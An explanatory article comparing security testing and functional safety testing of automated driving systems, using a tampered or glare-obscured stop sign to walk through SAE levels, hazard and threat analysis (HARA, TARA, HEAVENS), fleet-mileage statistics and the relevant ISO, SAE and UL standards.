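# Security testing of autonomous vehicles and how it differs from functional safety testing

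## Automated driving systems and the two kinds of testing

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving, from the sensors through to the steering and brakes. Engineers test these systems in two ways, which developed separately. Functional safety testing checks whether the car stays safe when parts fail or conditions are hard, while security testing checks whether it stays safe when someone is trying to make it fail. Both can reveal the same failure, such as a car rolling through a stop sign, but the cause is accidental in functional safety testing and deliberate in security testing. A car that passes functional safety tests may therefore still be unsafe when someone tries to deceive it.

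These cars are already in public service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had roughly 4,000 of them in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September, it offered public service in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, 2026, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*).

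### Who drives, and where

Plenty of cars that can steer themselves do not have an ADS. The usual yardstick is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. NHTSA, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains the levels to the public by who does what:

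| Level | SAE's name | The system | The human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Stays responsible and watches the road |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives | Takes over when the system asks |
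| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, within a limited area | Rides |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives, anywhere | Rides |

The term ADS covers only Levels 3 to 5, as stated in FAME's *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility. Features below Level 3 are usually called driver assistance. A level applies to the feature running at the moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 five minutes later. Automatic emergency braking has no level of its own because it intervenes only momentarily. SAE also defines the roles by the system's design, regardless of how people behave, so a person who negligently stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver. NHTSA tells American buyers that every car on sale still needs the driver's full attention at all times. Waymo's robotaxis operate at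 Level 4, but people ride in them as a service and do not buy them.

The level of automation affects how to interpret test results. If the software misses a stop sign at Level 2, an attentive driver may brake, but at Level 4 there is nobody to do so, and any protection has to come from the rest of the system.

A feature also has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather. Limiting the ODD improves safety, since a company whose cars cannot yet handle snow can keep them off snowy roads. It helps much less against an attacker, who can choose a sunny day and a street well inside the service area.

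### From the camera to the brakes

A traditional automated driving system is a chain of separate modules, each passing its result to the next. *SoK* (Shen, Wang et al., 2022), a survey of attacks on the AI parts of these systems, lists perception, localization, prediction and planning as the main modules. Sensing comes before them and control after.

The car's sensors supply the raw data. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar does a similar job with laser light. A satellite receiver and motion sensors add information about the car's own movement. A layer of software called middleware carries the data to the programs that need it and schedules their work. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* that some of these programs have hard deadlines, where a late answer can be catastrophic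 even if it is correct.

Perception identifies objects in the sensor data. For example, a neural network labels part of the camera image as a stop sign and assigns a confidence score. Tracking, which many authors count as part of perception, then matches the sign to its appearances in earlier images, so that the system does not lose it because of one bad image. Localization works out where the car is, often using a detailed map that may already include the stop line. Prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds, such as whether a cyclist on the crossing road will reach the junction first. Planning uses all of this to produce a path and a speed profile that falls to zero at the line. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

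An error early in this chain may or may not affect braking. At 50 km/h the car covers about 13.9 metres a second, and with gentle braking at 3 m/s² its stopping distance is v²/2a, or about 32 metres. If the camera can make out the sign from 80 metres away, the car travels another 48 metres, for nearly three and a half seconds, before it has to start braking. At ten images a second, the camera takes 34 images in that time. The detector could miss the sign in all of them and the car could still stop smoothly at the line, as long as detection works from then on. But a short run of misses close to the junction, just long enough for the tracker to drop the sign, might send the car straight through, even though the detector was right in most of the images.

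Shen and colleagues call this the gap between the AI component and the system. Their similar cases include an object that the detector misses while it is still far away, and a missed detection that object tracking compensates for. They also describe a gap between the physical world and the AI component's input. A researcher in a laboratory can change an image's pixels directly, but a person at the roadside can only change the physical scene, and those changes must still work after distance, angle and light have affected how they appear in the image.

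Some cars replace this chain with an end-to-end model, a single neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands or a path. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists DAVE-2, an early research network that steered from camera images, and openpilot, a driver-assistance program. It also lists EMMA, one of the newer vision-language driving models, which learn from images and text together and can produce both a driving path and a description of the scene with the same network. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that end-to-end designs were for demonstration only and that industry preferred modules, which are easier to debug and to constrain with fixed safety rules. That is no longer true, and it was somewhat overstated even then, since the same survey counts openpilot among the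 Level 2 systems for consumers.

The choice of design affects what a tester can measure. In a modular system, the tester can check whether the sign is in the list of objects that perception produces. A pure end-to-end network has no such list. Some end-to-end designs also output detected objects, which helps, but a correct label on the sign does not prove that the braking depends on it, so it is safer to measure what the car does.

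### The vocabulary of the tests

In functional safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm from the vehicle's own behaviour, such as brakes releasing without a command. The definition does not assume that anyone intends harm. In security, a threat is a way a person could deliberately cause harm through the vehicle. Each field has its own method for rating how serious a hazard or threat is.

An adversarial input is one that someone makes on purpose to cause an error in a machine-learning model. Its maker has searched for something the model gets wrong, whereas an ordinary difficult input, such as a sign half hidden by leaves, arises by chance. Engineers can try to estimate from driving data how often difficult inputs occur. Adversarial inputs have no natural rate to estimate, because they appear only when somebody decides to use them. This is perhaps the main reason why miles of uneventful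 driving are weak evidence of security.

A component-level test measures the error of one sensor or model in isolation, such as the share of images in which a detector misses the stop sign. A system-level test measures what the whole vehicle does, such as whether it collides or misses a stop. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues make the same distinction for attacks. They count a model-level attack as successful when the model errs, and a system-level attack as successful only when the error spreads until the vehicle violates one of its requirements. An "attack success rate" of 90 percent can therefore refer to wrong labels in one paper and to crashes in another.

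Tests also differ in whether the car's actions affect what it senses next. In a closed-loop test they do, so if the car brakes, the next camera images show the sign approaching more slowly. Replaying a recorded video to a detector is an open-loop test, since the detector's output doesn't change the video. Closed-loop tests can reveal errors that build up, as when a small steering mistake gives the camera a worse view of the lane, which leads to a larger mistake.

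Finally, tests differ in how much the tester knows about the system. White-box testers can see its internals, such as its code or the numerical weights of its neural networks, while black-box testers see only its behaviour. A manufacturer can do either kind of test, but outsiders usually have to test a commercial car as a black box. If they find no flaws, the system may be sound, or they may have missed flaws because they could not see inside it.

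### Two origins

Functional safety came to the car industry from industrial control, where an electronic system might have to shut a valve before a tank overflows. The general standard for such equipment, IEC 61508, is based on the idea that automatic protection should respond correctly to its inputs or fail in a predictable way. ISO 26262 adapted that standard for cars in 2011. The first edition covered only series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms, and the 2018 edition covers all road vehicles except mopeds. ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

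In functional safety, a fault, such as a cracked solder joint, can produce an error, such as a wrong wheel-speed reading, which can lead to a failure, such as brakes that no longer work as they should. Engineers try to interrupt this sequence with backup parts, monitoring and safe fallback states. They test these measures partly by fault injection, which means introducing a fault on purpose and watching how the system responds.

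An automated car can also miss a stop sign when every part is working, because the sun is low and the detector is not good enough. ISO 26262 does not cover that case, but a second standard, ISO 21448, does, under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *A Review on Safety Failures, Security Attacks, and Available Countermeasures* (Cui, Liew and colleagues, 2019) covers both kinds of failure, listing hardware, software, mechanical and communication failures separately from problems with weather, construction zones, poor road markings and broken signals. It then presents attacks as another route to the same losses. Its example is satellite positioning, where failed data and tampered data both disrupt the car's estimate of its position. The comparison is right about the consequences, but it leaves open whether a safeguard against the failure would also stop the tampering.

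The start of vehicle security can be dated more exactly, to 2010, when a team from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. The team had bought two Chevrolet Impalas, which had human drivers and no ADS, and shown that they could take over functions from the windshield wipers to the brakes. According to the University of Washington's *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021), the researchers treated the brake controller as a black box, trying many inputs without knowing its design. They found that they could put it into a test mode and then either keep the brakes from working or slam them on.

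Nothing in that controller had broken. It entered its test mode on command, so an engineer looking for malfunctions would have had little to report. Safety engineers had traditionally studied what happens when a part fails, but this part worked correctly while obeying an unauthorized person.

The attackers in the 2010 study first needed physical access to the car, which critics reasonably considered unrealistic. In a follow-up, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, the same team (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) accepted this criticism. They examined every external route into a modern car and found that remote compromise was feasible through many of them, including long-range wireless links.

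The team took the results to General Motors privately and did not name the company in public. GM's representatives did not believe some of the findings at first. According to the University of Washington, GM then hired an entire security team, NHTSA set up a cybersecurity unit with its own testing laboratory, and SAE wrote security standards. Savage, one of the two professors who led the work, recalled in UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020) that no carmaker had previously considered security a critical function. Both accounts come from the researchers' own universities, which were announcing prizes, so readers can discount the tone a little. But the new units and standards are real, and in 2015 a remote break-in led to the recall of Jeeps and other models.

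The car-hacking studies were about breaking into computers. A later line of work instead attacks the sensors' input, either by changing the car's surroundings or by sending a false signal into the sensor. The first paper in the survey by Shen and colleagues, from 2017, argued that adversarial examples in object detection were not a concern for autonomous vehicles. Two papers in 2018 responded with physical demonstrations against camera-based detectors. The survey covers 53 papers published by the end of 2021, of which 48 presented new attacks and only 8 presented new defences. More than 86 percent of the work targeted perception, most often cameras, and none of it studied prediction or planning.

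Most of this research does not show whether an attack would make the vehicle fail. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that traced an attack through to a vehicle failure. Much of that drop reflects filtering by venue and relevance, so it doesn't measure how rare such work is, but 21 is a small number for a whole field. Curran and colleagues reached a similar judgement from their own reading. They found that researchers measure success in such different ways that their attacks can't be compared, and that researchers rarely establish whether the car would do anything dangerous. They also found that the few studies that did produce dangerous driving provided little information about the range of situations in which it would happen.

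## How a malicious threat differs from a safety hazard

Before testing an automated car, engineers analyse what could go wrong and decide which dangers deserve the most attention. They use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) for safety, and threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for security. The two methods rate injuries in much the same way. They differ on likelihood, because engineers can estimate how often a camera will fail but have no comparable figure for how often somebody will decide to fool one.

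A Level 4 robotaxi could miss a stop sign and drive into crossing traffic because its camera has frozen and keeps sending an old image, because a working camera is facing a low sun, or because someone has tampered with the sign. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) assigns such causes to different standards. Electronic faults belong to ISO 26262, glare to ISO 21448 itself, and attacks that exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard.

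### A frozen camera

In a HARA, engineers list the ways a vehicle function could go wrong and pair each one with a driving situation. A failure to brake may do no harm on an empty road but kill someone at a busy junction, so engineers rate each pair separately on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures how well the driver or other people could still avoid the harm. At C3, they probably could not.

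Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. The levels run from A to D, with D the most demanding, and a hazard below A needs only ordinary quality management. ISO 26262 has a lookup table for finding the level, but adding the digits in the ratings gives the same answer as long as none of them is zero. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

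A side impact at 50 km/h can kill, so the missed stop sign rates S3 for severity. Exposure is E4 because a city robotaxi meets stop signs on almost every trip, and controllability is C3 because nobody is at the wheel. These ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D. In a Level 2 car with an attentive driver, C2 would be defensible, and the result would drop to ASIL C.

Exposure here refers to how often the car encounters stop signs and doesn't include an estimate of how often cameras freeze. Engineers deal with freezes afterwards, by making the camera and everything that depends on it reliable enough for ASIL D. For instance, they might add a check that detects when the image has stopped changing and stops the car safely.

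### A low sun

Unlike the frozen camera, a camera blinded by direct sunlight has no fault to repair. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) gives this as an example of a limitation that is not a malfunction. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, treats such cases as a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. The insufficiency is a gap in the system's specification or a technical limit, and the triggering condition turns it into dangerous behaviour. Here, the insufficiency is a detector that performs poorly in glare, and the triggering condition is the sun behind the sign.

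ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Low sun might start in area 3 and stay there until a test car misses a sign because of it. The developers then know about the problem, so it moves to area 2. If they change the software to slow the car at mapped junctions whenever glare overwhelms the camera, and tests show that this works, it moves to area 1. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the first move as hazard identification and the second as hazard mitigation. The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3.

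The possible injuries are the same as with the frozen camera, and there is still no driver to prevent them. But ISO 21448 does not assign an ASIL. Instead, developers set a limit on the remaining risk they will accept and collect evidence that they meet it. Part of that evidence is how often the triggering condition occurs. For low sun, they can work this out from street maps, the calendar and weather records. Suppose the sun is behind the stop sign in one approach in 1,000, and the car misses the sign in one in 1,000 of those. The car will then run a stop sign because of glare about once in a million approaches, a rate the developers can compare with their limit.

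### A tampered sign

A TARA starts from assets, the things worth protecting, such as the car's ability to recognise signs. A damage scenario is a harmful outcome, here a collision at the junction, and a threat scenario is a set of actions that could lead to it. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario. Analysts rate the impact of the damage and the feasibility of each path, and combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

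ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a rating method. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) offers one that fits the standard and is simple enough to apply by hand. It has four impact categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the safety rating must come from ISO 26262, so HARA and TARA use the same injury scale.

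HEAVENS then takes a weighted average of the four categories, and the choice of weights can change the severity rating. A fatal crash scores 100 for safety. If the other categories score zero and all four count equally, the average is 25, which is only "major". If safety counts ten times as much as each of the others, the average is 77, which is "severe". Lautenbach and colleagues weight safety by ten in their example of a speed limiter for trucks, and anyone using the method for a driverless car should probably do the same.

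HEAVENS rates the feasibility of an attack by scoring the expertise needed, knowledge of the system, window of opportunity and equipment from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The total is then divided by 12. A result of at least 0.8 is high, at least 0.6 is medium, at least 0.3 is low, and anything less is very low. Covering up a stop sign takes no expertise (3), inside knowledge (3) or special equipment (3), and the window is large (2) because the sign stands beside a public road all day. The result is 11/12, or 0.92, which is high. A subtle alteration that people would ignore but a neural network would misread might need an expert (1) with sensitive knowledge of the detector (1), while the window and equipment scores stay the same. That gives 7/12, or 0.58, which is low.

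Lautenbach and colleagues recommend using the rating of the easiest path, so tampering with the sign counts as highly feasible. With a severe impact, the risk value is 5.

| Cause | What is wrong | How likelihood enters the rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | A part has failed | How often the car meets stop signs | ASIL D |
| Low sun | The detector copes badly with glare | How often the sun is behind a sign | One miss in a million approaches |
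| Tampering | Someone has altered the sign | How easily someone could alter it | Risk value 5 |

HARA and TARA results cannot be converted into each other, which is one reason researchers have tried to merge the two methods. The TARA result also depends heavily on the choice of scale. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) shows that two of the three example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 give the lowest feasibility rating to every attack that requires physical access. The paper is about a car's electronics, but the same rule, applied carelessly to a road sign, would make tampering look very difficult even though any passer-by could do it.

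### Exposure that someone chooses

HEAVENS also rates exposure, as part of the window of opportunity, but unlike in a HARA, the rating depends on whether an attacker can trigger the situation. The lowest level is for a rare moment that the attacker cannot trigger. The highest is for anything that is always active or that the attacker can trigger, and Lautenbach and colleagues give sensors as an example. A situation that almost never arises lowers the rating in a HARA but can still get the highest exposure rating in a TARA if an attacker can trigger it.

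This causes trouble when analysts put deliberate acts into a HARA. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies both methods to the same weaknesses of camera-based perception. Its HARA includes a row for crafted adversarial inputs, with an exposure rating like any other hazard. It is hard to see what driving data could support that rating. Pavlitska et al. state that their risk levels are their own judgement and do not come from incident records.

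Let q be the share of driving hours spent in some condition, and f the chance of a failure per hour in that condition. In ordinary traffic, the overall failure rate is the sum of q × f over all conditions, so a condition with a tiny q adds almost nothing, even if f is 1. If an attacker can create the condition, a low q no longer offers any protection. The risk then depends on f, and the attacker will look for a condition where f is high.

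That limits what test mileage can prove. Suppose a fleet drives N hours without a failure, and each hour has the same independent probability p of a failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, so the rate is below 3/N with 95 percent confidence. For a million hours without a failure, that limit is three failures per million hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars, about as many as Waymo has, could drive a million hours in less than eleven days if the cars never stopped.

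The million hours still provide some evidence about low sun. If one hour in 1,000 has low sun, the fleet has driven about 1,000 such hours, and the same rule puts the failure rate in those conditions below about three per 1,000 hours. Now suppose that a certain pattern on a sign makes the car miss the sign every time, but would arise by chance only once in a trillion hours. The fleet will almost certainly never meet it. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/(Nq), where N is the number of hours driven and q is the fraction of hours in which the pattern appears. Here that limit is three million, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed one. The bound on the average failure rate is still correct, but a person who makes the pattern can cause a failure on the first attempt.

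Testers can tamper with a sign themselves and measure how often a car fails to recognize it. If the car passes the sign 300 times and recognizes it every time, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent per pass. That figure applies only to the kind of tampering and the conditions they tested.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that, for an artificial dataset, an adversary could reliably find a model's errors even when it was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. The paper adds that nobody had shown the same tight relationship between error rate and vulnerability to attack for images, so we can infer little from this figure about any actual camera. But the proof rules out the general argument that a low enough error rate makes a model secure.

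### Sensors that fail together

A common remedy for an unreliable sensor is to add a second one of a different type. Cui and colleagues recommend combining sensors because no single type works well in all conditions. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 approaches, and their misses are independent, both will miss it once in 100 million approaches.

Safety engineers already know that the misses may not be independent, since fog, for instance, can affect both sensors. If just 1 percent of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the lidar, both will miss the obstacle about once in a million approaches, a hundred times more often than if their misses were independent. But fog occurs at some natural rate, and engineers can measure how much it degrades each sensor.

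An attacker can deliberately look for a single cause that makes both the camera and the lidar miss an object. The probability that both miss is the probability that the camera misses, multiplied by the probability that the lidar misses when the camera does. That second probability may be small in ordinary traffic. An attacker who designs an object to defeat both sensors tries to raise it towards 1, and no amount of ordinary driving data shows how close they can get. Researchers have tested such attacks on fused camera and lidar perception in simulated drives.

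Lockstep microcontrollers run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results, which catches random errors very well. But Breier and Hou point out that researchers have deliberately induced faults in ASIL D-certified lockstep chips. They conclude that functional safety mechanisms alone do not provide resistance to attack.

Redundancy still makes an attack harder. Deceiving two kinds of sensor takes more skill than deceiving one, and someone standing at the junction cannot easily change a stop line stored in the car's map. Analysts can account for this in a TARA by giving the attack a lower feasibility rating, but they cannot justify multiplying two accidental failure rates and presenting the result as protection against an attacker.

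### Adaptation and risk after release

Attackers can study a defence and adapt to it, whereas a safety hazard doesn't respond to the measures taken against it. A lens hood that reduces the sun's glare this winter will work next winter too. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the defender's task depends on who moves first. If attackers commit to a method first, their inputs follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect examples and train a model on them. If the defender has to commit first, attackers can design their inputs around the finished model, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found to be less robust than originally reported.

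Attackers mostly have the advantage over a car on the road, because its maker has already committed to a design and they can take their time looking for weaknesses. The maker can respond with software updates, but only after somebody notices the problem.

This also complicates the SOTIF areas, where "unknown" means unknown to the developers. An attacker may already know about a scenario the developers have not found. Ordinary test driving tends to uncover the common scenarios first, which makes sense for preventing accidents, but it leaves rare ones that an attacker could find by searching deliberately.

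The risk can also change while the car stays the same. Suppose a researcher publishes a working method for the subtle sign attack above. The attacker now needs to be only proficient (2), and the necessary knowledge is public (3). The total rises from 7 to 10 out of 12, or 0.83, and feasibility goes from low to high. The path's risk value rises from 4 to 5 with HEAVENS, and would rise from 3 to 5 with the example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434, which *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) summarises.

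Breier and Hou found jumps like this in the standard's example scale, where points measure difficulty. An attack that takes up to a month scores 4 points for time, and one that takes up to six months scores 17, yet the "medium" band is only six points wide. One of the four attack steps they rated could be rated anywhere from very low to high, depending on whether the method was already public and who the attacker was. They argue that neither factor is related to how well the component resists attack.

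Safety risk also changes over time as parts wear out and cities change their junctions. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on watching for problems after release. But wear usually spreads through a fleet gradually, whereas a published attack can affect every car with the same software at once. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) warns that a threat model may be obsolete by the time someone finishes updating it, and recommends assessing risk continuously.

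### Are adversarial inputs just another triggering condition?

Some researchers doubt that adversarial inputs need separate treatment. A sticker on a sign and a low sun can expose the same weakness in a detector, even though nothing in the car is broken. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists glare, weather and electromagnetic interference among the triggering conditions, and interference can be accidental or deliberate. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) applies this idea by treating a compromised sensor as a performance limitation and using the SOTIF process to check whether the rest of the system stays safe. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) suggests using adversarial examples to simulate bad weather and sensor failures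 in tests.

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, along with deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. This exclusion only determines which standard applies, and even that is not entirely clear for an altered road sign, because ISO 21448 covers the effects of a car's surroundings, including passive infrastructure such as stop signs. A football sticker on a stop sign could be vandalism by a teenager with no interest in cars, or it could be an attack, and the car's camera cannot distinguish the two.

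The objection seems right about repairing the weakness. A better detector helps against both accidental and malicious causes, and so does a safe response when the car is suddenly outside its operational design domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that standards should require such a response. The objection fails when developers have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, because that decision takes into account how often a triggering condition occurs. A survey of street signs could estimate how often football stickers appear on them. But a sticker designed to fool a particular detector may have a recorded frequency of zero, and developers who used that number would leave the threat out of their calculation until somebody tried it.

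Safety and security priorities can also differ. Pavlitska and colleagues judged that implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in the air, matter relatively little for safety but more for security, because an attacker could provoke them deliberately. A team that used only the safety ranking might leave that weakness until last.

### Why not just remove the sign?

Gilmer and colleagues make a more practical objection to the many papers motivated by an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. An attacker who wants a crash has no reason to keep the changes small. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over is much easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. They looked for a real system where an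 attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original input, and could not find a compelling one.

TARA partly supports them. When two paths lead to the same damage, the easier one determines the rating, so the subtle path adds nothing to the risk value of 5. Breier and Hou formalize this rule in their method to identify when a simpler path makes a sophisticated one irrelevant. A carmaker with a limited budget should therefore make sure its cars can handle a missing sign before it worries about subtle stickers.

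The rule works only if the damage is the same, though. A missing sign also endangers human drivers, who may report it within hours. An alteration that people ignore could stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. A map that contains the stop line can also make up for a missing sign, but if the detector reports a different sign with high confidence, the car has to determine whether the map is out of date. The stop sign also suits the objection because it is so easy to remove. The crude equivalent is less clear for an attack that makes a car detect an obstacle on an empty road.

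The objection was a fair criticism of research that considered only invisible changes, and it is a good reason to study missing signs and other crude tampering, and to measure what the whole car does. It doesn't work as an argument against security testing in general, because knocking over a sign is itself a deliberate attack.

### Ordinary errors and worst cases

Some defences against adversarial inputs make a model worse at ordinary ones. Gilmer and colleagues found this in many of the papers they reviewed, and argued that a detector that resists tiny changes but misses more unaltered stop signs is not obviously an improvement. Robustness to one kind of change also may not extend to others. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the rules it was designed for, but it failed completely when they changed only the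 background of the images, even though the digits were still easy to read.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this in a separate subsection. He argues that a standard test set does not represent the conditions a deployed model will face, and that for security, how easily errors can be found and repeated matters more than how many there are. He considers it as unrealistic to assume that attackers are always present as to assume that they never are. He says designers should estimate how often attacks will happen and choose accordingly. In an example he cites, a defended image classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

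Suppose a defence doubles the rate at which a vehicle misses ordinary stop signs, from one to two in 10,000 approaches, but cuts the miss rate at tampered signs from 90 to 40 percent. It adds 0.0001 misses per ordinary approach and prevents 0.5 per tampered one, so it reduces missed signs overall only if more than about one approach in 5,000 involves a tampered sign. The share on real roads is probably far lower, so on these invented but not unreasonable numbers, the defence would cause more missed signs than it prevented.

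This is a strong argument against making worst-case robustness the only goal. However, it assumes that every miss is equally harmful and that the share of tampered signs stays the same. An attacker can choose the most dangerous junction and may tamper with more signs once the attack proves to work. The argument also applies only to defences that make ordinary driving less safe. If the car slows down at every mapped junction until it can see that the crossing road is clear, it is better protected against glare, missing signs and stickers, though the journey takes slightly longer.

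## What standards and regulations require to be tested

No international automotive standard describes how to test whether a robotaxi still stops at a tampered stop sign, or sets a pass mark for such a test. Most standards and regulations let manufacturers choose their own tests but require them to justify the choice. A tampered sign is not clearly covered by either the safety documents, which deal with faults and difficult conditions, or the security documents, which deal mainly with attacks on a car's electronics.

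Standards from bodies such as ISO and SAE are voluntary, although carmakers often write them into contracts with suppliers. UN regulations are binding in the countries that apply them.

### Faults and difficult conditions

Under ISO 26262, engineers test the software, the hardware and the whole vehicle against safety requirements, more thoroughly at higher ASILs. Suppose a piece of code applies the brakes if it detects a stop sign and the car is moving. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. It also recommends fault injection. For the frozen camera, testers could freeze the image on purpose as the car approaches the junction. The car has to detect the fault and respond while it can still stop at the line.

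The person who judges the result is often a colleague of the people who did the work. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, describes how independent a functional safety assessor must be at each ASIL. ASIL A requires no assessment, and ASIL B only recommends one, by somebody other than the author of the work. ASIL C requires an assessor from outside the team. ASIL D requires one who is independent of the whole department in management, resources and release authority, but who can still work for the same company.

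Deliberate manipulation is outside the scope of ISO 26262. However, the 2018 edition requires companies to keep their safety and security teams in contact, which lets safety engineers refer such problems to the security team.

ISO 21448 requires developers to test that the car copes with known hazardous scenarios, such as low sun, and to search for unknown ones, for instance through long road trials. The developers then evaluate for themselves whether the evidence is good enough to release the car. Cybersecurity threats are outside the scope of this standard too.

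### Attacks on electronics

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from concept to decommissioning. It does not prescribe any particular security technology. Manufacturers must check that components meet their security requirements and that the finished vehicle meets its security goals, but they can choose the methods. The standard recommends, but does not require, that they also test components for weaknesses nobody has identified yet, for example through penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

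Wooderson (2025) calls the testing requirements "very high-level" in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*. The two documents named in the title are meant to add detail to them.

The first, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, develops cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which set how rigorous security work should be, much as ASILs do for safety. Analysts derive the level from a threat's impact and its attack vector (whether the attacker needs physical access or can work over a network). More rigour can mean broader testing, such as adding penetration tests and fuzzing (automated testing with many varied inputs) to ordinary requirements checks. It can also mean choosing test cases more thoroughly. Wooderson proposes that CAL 2 should require an assessor from outside the team and CAL 3 one from outside the department, matching ASIL C and D.

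A high CAL is evidence of careful engineering, but the car may still be easy to attack. The draft therefore adds targeted attack feasibility, which specifies how difficult an attack should be once the protections are in place. For example, a carmaker could tell its camera supplier that the feasibility of fooling the detector with a subtly altered sign must be no higher than "low". As of December 2025, Wooderson expected this part to be an informative annex, so companies could ignore it and still conform.

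The second document, ISO/SAE TR 8477, covers security testing itself. It is a technical report that will contain only guidance, with references to SAE International's 90-page *Cybersecurity Testing, Verification, and Validation Methods* (2025). Wooderson expected both ISO/SAE documents in early 2026, but ISO/SAE (2026) released 8475 in July as a draft, and they list 8477 as a project with a planned number.

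### Safety cases for automated driving

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. It lists many topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, but sets no pass marks for road tests. An independent assessor, who may be an employee of the developer, then checks the argument. The standard also calls for a security plan but leaves most of the detail to other standards.

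ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) applies a similar idea to the AI inside a car. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to AI that works as built but not well enough. It covers testing the AI component, integrating it into the larger system, choosing between virtual and physical testing, and validating safety. ISO did not attempt detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk because cars use AI in many ways and the technology changes quickly. Developers instead build an assurance argument for each project and re-evaluate it after release.

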